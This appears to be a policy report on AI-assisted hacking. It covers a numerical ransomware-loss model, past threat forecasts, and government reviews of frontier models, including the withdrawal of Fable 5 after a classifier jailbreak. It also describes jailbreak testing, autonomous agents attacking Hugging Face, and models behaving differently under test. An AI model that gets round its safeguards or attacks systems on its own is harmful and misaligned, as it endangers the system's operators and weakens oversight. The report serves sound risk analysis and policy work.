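Officials are less sure whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The International AI Safety Report left that question open in February. The NCSC has since warned that frontier AI could shift the balance towards attackers, according to Futurescot. But the British government uses the same kind of model to find flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to discover, according to the NCSC's director of operations, cited in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats* (Witts, 2026).

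### A numerical model of ransomware

In a project led from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack. In the case they document most fully, criminal groups of about ten skilled people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through a known flaw in internet-connected software. The groups copy each victim's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom.

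The researchers first estimated the yearly losses without AI:

losses = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × cost per success.

Nobody has counted these groups. The researchers started with an estimated 700 "affiliates", criminals who carry out attacks with other people's ransomware. They narrowed this number by estimating in turn how many were skilled groups, how many attacked companies of this size, how many both stole and encrypted data, and how many got in through software flaws. This left about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. Three methods of estimating how many attempts each group makes a year gave 150, 350 and 400, and the researchers settled on 200.

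They then divided the attack into steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and estimated each step's chance of success, given success in the step before. They treated finding a target and obtaining the tools as certain.

| Step | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Break in through the flaw | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 70% |
| Explore the network | 85% |
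| Move to other computers | 65% |
| Collect valuable data | 90% |
| Keep remote control of the malware | 90% |
| Copy the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt files and block recovery | 80% |

Multiplying these gives each attempt a 6.4% chance of success. Ten groups each making 200 attempts a year would therefore succeed about 128 times. Each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, since only about 30% of victims pay the ransom. Total losses would come to about $102 million a year.

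To account for AI, the researchers linked each uncertain part of the calculation to one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards. Experts assumed that attackers had an AI able to solve a particular task and every easier one, then estimated quantities such as the chance of a break-in. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the general approach, which lets a tester turn a benchmark score into a rough estimate of harm.

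Some of the links are weak. The researchers used Cybench for ransom negotiations, although they acknowledged that neither benchmark suited them.

The next table shows the same simple multiplication using the most likely values from simulated experts (copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as different security specialists). The middle column is based on the best benchmark results of October 2025, and the last on a hypothetical AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks.

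| | No AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Cost per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Yearly losses | $102 million | About $260 million | About $590 million |

No single change is dramatic. Losses grow two and a half times in the middle column because several small increases multiply.

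Murray and colleagues accounted for the experts' uncertainty by turning each expert's best guess and plausible range into a probability distribution. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew one value from each of that expert's distributions and multiplied the values together, repeating this 100,000 times. With the AI of October 2025, 90% of the results fell between $9 million and $1.7 billion a year. With an AI that solves both benchmarks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion.

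The most common result for October 2025 was $103 million, almost the same as the $102 million estimated without AI, but this does not show that AI made no difference. The $102 million is the product of separate best guesses. When many uncertain numbers are multiplied, a few very large results stretch the distribution upwards, and the most common result can be well below that kind of product. The $260 million in the table is therefore the fairer comparison.

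The model leaves out improvements in defences and assumes that attackers can make full use of the AI, both of which raise the estimate. The benchmark scores are more than a year old, which lowers it. The best AI models of late 2026 get full marks on several harder tests, so the last column is probably the better guide to what attackers could do with them.

The simulated experts estimated that the AI of 2025 would reduce the harm from two of the nine kinds of attack: espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. They thought the AI's mistakes would slow down attackers who were already skilled. GTG-1002's trouble with invented findings makes this more plausible, but the researchers think part of the estimated decrease came from the simulated experts giving ranges that were too narrow.

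### The nine human experts

Murray and colleagues also asked 43 human security specialists about the ransomware case, and nine agreed to take part. For each value, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible figures, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two figures. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, and answered again. A full set for one kind of attack requires 50 estimates from each expert, which helps explain why the other 34 didn't take part.

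The humans expected AI to increase losses much more than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons by over ten times as much. The simulated estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human ones on average, but those for the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. Because these factors are multiplied together, three that are each 70% lower would make the total about 97% lower, so smaller disagreements on each factor can produce very different forecasts.

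Some answers were questionable. One expert's estimate for attacks with AI was a third of the figure without it, possibly because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer regardless of how difficult the benchmark task was. Experts whose answers were far from the group's average should have been less confident, and some were, but others showed almost no such pattern.

Nine volunteers can't represent the security profession, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to spend weeks on the exercise. The researchers describe their figures as illustrative and advise against using them for decisions without further checks. That caution seems right for the totals, but the exercise is still useful for showing where experts disagree.

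### How earlier forecasts have turned out

In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* predicted that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. The NCSC also expected AI to raise the global ransomware threat.

The first half of the forecast has probably come true, if only because attackers have used AI in operations they could hardly have run as fast without it. The statistics can't show much more than that. Ransomware appeared in a growing share of breaches in Verizon's 2025 study, and Murray and colleagues cite a count of active ransomware groups that rose from 68 in 2023 to 95 in 2024. But they also cite a survey in which the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025, and recovery costs fell sharply too. AI may have made attacks worse while something else, such as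 better backups, reduced the damage. The forecast never said how large the increase would be, so it can't be tested against these figures.

The NCSC's 2025 outlook made some riskier predictions. It expected finding and exploiting flaws to be the most important development, and Mythos supports that. It also expected AI to shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation, which fits Google's findings in 2026. But the lone activist's WordPress exploit and the Chinese students' zero-days suggest that advanced uses of AI spread beyond the most capable states sooner than the NCSC expected.

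Two cases cast some doubt on the NCSC's judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" by 2027. Nobody directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the exploit system that Google found in November also ran without human help, though only against flaws that already had fixes. Whether either case contradicts the judgement depends on what the NCSC meant by "advanced", and on whether a laboratory accident counts as somebody developing an attack. Even an attack that clearly qualified wouldn't prove the odds wrong, because "unlikely" meant a 25–35% chance.

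### The case that known controls will be enough

Many security specialists think public claims about AI hacking go far beyond the evidence. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports the views of several of them after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne takes the incidents seriously but objects to people using them "as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". Matt Hartman, a former official at the US civilian agency for network defence, says companies can already monitor their agents, restrict their permissions and watch for unusual behaviour. He accepts that these measures will make the agents somewhat slower and less capable.

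In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of agents like the one at Hugging Face could, within 6 to 12 months, build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) capable of "taking over the entire internet". Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei hadn't explained how the agents would break into so many systems, or how the botnet would survive and escape the police.

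Martin's argument is stronger. The July swarm attacked a single company, which shut it out. Taking over the whole internet would require defeating many different kinds of systems while thousands of defenders responded. Amodei's deadline isn't until September 2027. A much smaller attack could still be a disaster, and Martin's objections don't rule one out.

Matt Tait, who used to work for Britain's signals intelligence agency, sees "zero chance" of Anthropic's best models copying themselves and running in the wild, because they need machines that are practically supercomputers. His argument counters a former Anthropic employee's claim that a deployed model would copy itself to thousands of computers and nobody could unplug it. It doesn't address the worry raised by Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents did their damage while running on OpenAI's own computers and did not need to copy themselves.

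The main reply to the specialists is that people often fail to use controls they already have, as slow patching and OpenAI's response to its June alert both showed. In the ransomware model, if companies patched fast enough to halve the chance of a break-in, losses with the AI of October 2025 would fall from about $260 million to $130 million, not far above the level without AI. With the same patching, losses would still be about $295 million if attackers had an AI that solves both benchmarks. Known controls could therefore offset much of the loss that AI adds, but companies would have to apply them far more thoroughly than they do now and keep improving their defenses as the models improve.

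### No figure for foreign tampering

None of these assessments gives a probability that a foreign state will tamper with a widely used model. The NCSC comes closest, judging that attackers will "almost certainly" exploit AI systems connected to companies' networks and listing attacks through suppliers as one method. But this judgement covers every way of attacking an AI system, including ordinary software flaws and instructions hidden in an email, so it could be correct even if nobody ever planted a trigger in a model's weights.

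Murray and colleagues' model covers only the misuse of AI for hacking, and extending it to tampering would be difficult. The model starts with how often an attack happens without AI's help and multiplies that by how much AI increases it. The researchers note that this fails for attacks that don't yet occur, since any multiple of zero is zero. There is no publicly confirmed case of a state planting a trigger in a popular model, so forecasters would have to guess the number of attempts.

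## What checks of new models have found and changed

The best evidence on whether checking AI models reduces the danger they pose comes from the few models that governments examined or restricted in 2026. In June the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market, although British and American testers had tried to break the safeguards of one of them before its release.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

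Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to the vetted organisations in Project Glasswing. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 took over when a classifier detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

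Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software flaws despite classifiers meant to stop it. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem in a White House call about another matter on 11 June. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. On 12 June, officials spent hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, but it refused. At about 5:20 pm, the government sent an export control order that gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

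The order required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. The shutdown also affected the NSA, which was using the latest version of Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

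The legal basis was shaky. The Commerce Department relied on its power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the move unprecedented. Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and it had published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Just Security had predicted that courts would immediately frustrate any permit system without a plausible statutory basis, but this was barely tested because Anthropic complied the same evening and negotiations ended the restrictions 18 days later.

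Accounts differ on how serious Amazon's discovery was. Press reports summarised by Mayer Brown described a bypass that let users find zero-days and write working exploits. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described a few minor, already known flaws. It later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to demonstrate an exploit, and all eight other models Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do that too.

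If that is right, the withdrawn model added almost no risk, because an attacker could have got the same help from a cheaper model that was still available. Anthropic is not a neutral source, and Katie Moussouris, the outside specialist who called the government's response wildly disproportionate, had reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. But Amazon and the government also have the report and can run the same models, so they could easily expose a false claim.

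Officials had a better case for the shutdown on the afternoon of 12 June than a week later. They knew that somebody had got round the safeguards on one of the world's best hacking models within days of its release, and they couldn't yet know how far the technique would go. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that unauthorised Chinese access was another worry. Because a government can reverse a shutdown but not a break-in, there was a reason to act early, though it supports a pause of a few days much better than one of 18 days. It also does little to justify withdrawing Mythos 5, whose users were supposed to have its hacking abilities, unless the worry about Chinese access concerned that model.

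### The terms of their return

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Nextgov reports that Anthropic had first agreed to steps to limit abuse of Fable 5's hacking capabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists those steps as commitments and doesn't call them conditions.

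The immediate change was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would need about 70 attempts for an even chance of one success, which would give Anthropic many chances to detect the attacker through its monitoring. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so users are inconvenienced by the fix for a gap that Anthropic says wasn't dangerous.

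Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own staff working alongside the testers. It will report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, provide research teams and computing for government tests, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. Access to the safeguards may be the most useful of these, because the order's benchmark measures only how well a model can hack. Nobody disputed that Fable's underlying model could hack, and the argument was about what ordinary users could get out of it.

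### Why earlier testing hadn't settled the matter

Anthropic reports that its staff, private firms, the US government and AISI spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before launch. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, spent more than 1,000 of those hours without discovering a universal jailbreak, a method that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. AISI made some progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic disclosed this on launch day and warned that completely preventing jailbreaks was probably impossible.

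The tests had therefore more or less predicted what Amazon found. But Anthropic and the government hadn't agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing the model, and more testing wouldn't have resolved that disagreement. Anthropic treated a narrow jailbreak as an expected defect that it could repair, while officials treated it as a reason to act within a day.

The design of the classifiers made a misunderstanding more likely. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small failure wouldn't let anything dangerous through. Someone who gets one of these requests past the classifiers has technically bypassed the safeguards but gained little. Blocking more such requests makes a model safer, but it also creates more minor bypasses for people to find and report.

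Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two. A scale like this should help, but the companies writing it make money by keeping their models on sale, so a government would want to decide for itself what score justifies withdrawing a model.

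One office's tests also don't necessarily reassure another. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that the talks that restored the models involved the Commerce Department, the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the NSA. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that NSA reviewers had been among those worried about jailbreaks, but Anthropic says CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

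### The request to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices, those of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, asked it to restrict the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before release. An unnamed source said officials asked because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Lutnick also wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

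The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. In a memo quoted by The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, after 13 days of restricted access.

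OpenAI did not think the model was as dangerous as officials feared. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that the strongest version found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with building blocks for exploits, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI also objected to making such government reviews the norm, arguing that they keep the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else.

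The review may have improved the product. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) quotes Altman as calling government testing good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". But Altman didn't say what the changes were, so outsiders can't tell whether officials found a serious weakness, asked for minor adjustments or wanted something unrelated to security. In OpenAI's later jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests. That is a discouraging sign about the safeguards that came out of the process, though the tests may include attacks that nobody knew about in July.

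Officials have also given conflicting public accounts of whether they approve new models. When Axios reported that OpenAI had received approval, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. But a week earlier, Lutnick wrote of working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. After what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to treat a government request almost as an order.

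### What the restricted release of Mythos Preview gained

The best example of a restriction that helped defenders began without a government order. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of defenders and makers of critical software, and postponed a general release until it had stronger safeguards. There is no complete public count of the flaws this group fixed as a result, but Mozilla's fixes to Firefox and Mosk's study suggest that the benefits were substantial.

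The public got a model of similar ability, with safeguards, about two months after the restricted release began. The first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks came out in October, roughly four months after that. A six-month head start is more useful than a two-month one. Organisations typically need less than two months to install a fix, but somebody first has to find the flaw and write the fix, and many organisations take much longer to install it.

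Anthropic's April plan gave defenders access before attackers could get it. The June directive instead took Mythos 5 away mostly from people Anthropic had chosen because they protect important systems. Even under the April plan, access didn't always reach the right people. Nextgov describes a troubled rollout within the US government, including at an important cyber security agency that was an obvious candidate for the model.

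Anthropic found the danger in its own tests and accepted the delay, so this case supports staged release more than it supports a government examination. A government check would add more when a developer is less cautious, or when two companies judge similar models differently. OpenAI, for instance, released GPT-5.5 to the public even though it was about as good at hacking as early versions of Mythos Preview.

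### The weaknesses in cryptography

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed the most serious known discovery from testing unreleased models. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. This cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. The companies told the US government promptly and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public.

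To fix this kind of flaw, organisations have to replace the affected methods rather than install an ordinary patch. In this case the replacements are the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and which NIST adopted to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years over the switch but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

The warning caused confusion. On 30 November Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, though independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Two days later the NSA urged a faster move to those same standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day it joined two other offices in denying any "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even security experts struggled to judge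 the danger, and that cryptocurrencies plunged. Britain's NCSC cleared up part of the confusion on 3 December. Its technology chief said the new discovery concerned other algorithms, ones already in use, and called it new and valid, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

Outsiders could check an earlier discovery more easily. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack by Mythos Preview on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and a smaller advance against a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, so Anthropic could publish them. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by a cryptographer, explains that anyone can verify a complete attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the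 keys. A claimed speed-up is harder to verify, because even when a computer has checked the proof, experts have to make sure it proves the right statement. In December the public had neither code nor a proof and had to rely on the word of two companies and two governments. That was probably unavoidable, since publishing the method would have helped attackers before anyone had switched.

This case is good evidence for testing models before release and for having someone in government to tell about discoveries. It is weaker evidence for a government examination, because the companies' own researchers made the discovery. The time gained may also be short. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third developer probably could too. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking. If the same lag applied in cryptography and a closed model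 with this skill came out in December, anyone could download an equivalent between April and July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI would just about have finished their own switch by then, but most other organisations probably wouldn't have.

### Who found the problems

| Case in 2026 | Who raised the concern | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Defenders got the model first and fixed many flaws |
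| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Amazon, then other companies | Shutdown, new classifier, more access for government testers |
| GPT-5.6, June to July | US officials, because of its general ability | 13-day limited preview and undisclosed changes |
| Cryptography, December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Official call for a faster move to newer standards |

On the public record, governments have mostly acted on what companies told them. The GPT-5.6 restriction is the only one that officials started, and no specific flaw is publicly known to have prompted it. Government testers have still contributed. AISI got further towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 than the outside groups did, and CAISI tested the repaired safeguards. A classified programme may also have found things that nobody can disclose.

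### The case for checks

A government that first sees a model on release day can only react. With a few weeks' notice, it can warn the operators of power grids and banks, arrange early access for them, and question the developer while changes are still easy to make. The contrast between the month of previews for GPT-5.6 and the rushed Friday over Fable 5 supports this argument, even though testers had seen Fable too. The main objection is that developers supplied the early warnings voluntarily. A voluntary check adds least when developers already cooperate, and it can't cover those who refuse to take part.

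Governments also know things that developers don't. The NSA knows which military systems use a given algorithm and what foreign spies can already do. It can also brief allies through classified channels, as it did with Britain before the December announcement. Because the NSA breaks into foreign networks, it has a reason to leave some flaws unfixed, but in December it pushed for a fix.

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained in June that officials had done no preparatory work and hired none of the necessary experts. He called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. The criticism fits June better than July, when CAISI had a defined job and access to OpenAI's engineers.

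The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government benchmark that can tell when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold would be a stronger basis for any future law than Biden's 2023 order was. That seems right for a model's abilities, but the Fable dispute shows that a law would also need a threshold for failed safeguards.

### Objections to the American scheme

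The easiest objection to support is that the checks are secret. The NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money, though adding them to the process would take time. The paper also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

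Some secrecy is defensible, because a public hacking test would show adversaries what the NSA worries about, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But these concerns apply to the test questions and hardly at all to the rules. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a simple measure of computing or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Export rules for computer chips already use public measures such as processor speed.

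Checks may also favour large firms. OpenAI could station engineers in Washington and Anthropic could offer the government computing power, while a start-up with one good model might manage neither. Small developers have some protection because few of them build models near the frontier. Small customers have less, since a security company outside the first 20 or 100 organisations given early access has to compete with rivals that already have a better tool. Some inequality is justified because critical infrastructure needs early access more than most businesses do, but without published criteria nobody can tell whether a company got access for the systems it protects or through its connections.

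Critics on the left and right worry that the government could use the checks for political leverage. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, first on safety and later on what a model may express. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. It points out that the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court when the Commerce Department acted against the company's models.

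The evidence from June doesn't establish that the decision was politically motivated. The government restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later, which weakens the idea that it was simply punishing Anthropic, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate. Concern remains because outsiders couldn't detect an improper demand. Altman's "many changes" could all be about hacking, but nobody outside the talks can confirm that. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law makes the process transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

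RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that release limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models. The direct delay has been modest. Thirteen days is about 6% to 11% of a lead of 4 to 7 months, and OpenAI could keep working on its next model in the meantime. The damage to foreign customers' trust could be larger. They learned in June that Washington could cut them off within hours, which no government can do to a company running a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers. A short, predictable review would do less damage than an unpredictable one of the same average length.

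The objection about open models is harder to answer. The American framework leaves them out, and Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, argued in June that the export controls were really hurting only organisations that needed to test their own systems. That appears to have been true for the abilities in Amazon's report, since older models had them too. It was less true of Mythos-level hacking, which no open-weight model matched until the autumn. Checking closed models can therefore still give defenders some months before open models match the most advanced abilities.

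### Limits of a single test before release

Testers spend far less time on a model than its users later do. If testers find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as about three per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 20,000 users who each spent an hour trying would find about 60. Most users are less skilled than hired testers, so the real number would be lower, but Anthropic said its models reached hundreds of millions of people. Automated searches partly make up for testers' limited time. OpenAI used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a standard AI chip, to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and it still set up a process to fix those that people would find later.

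A model's practical abilities can also grow after its release, as users give it better tools, combine it with other programs or let it work for longer. OpenAI acknowledges that benchmark thresholds can't capture all of these gains. Safeguards also get stronger or weaker, so a test result describes only the version tested. Models may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

Some dangers appear before any customer has access to a model. The cryptographic weaknesses came from unreleased models, so a check at release would have come too late, as it would have for the Hugging Face attack.
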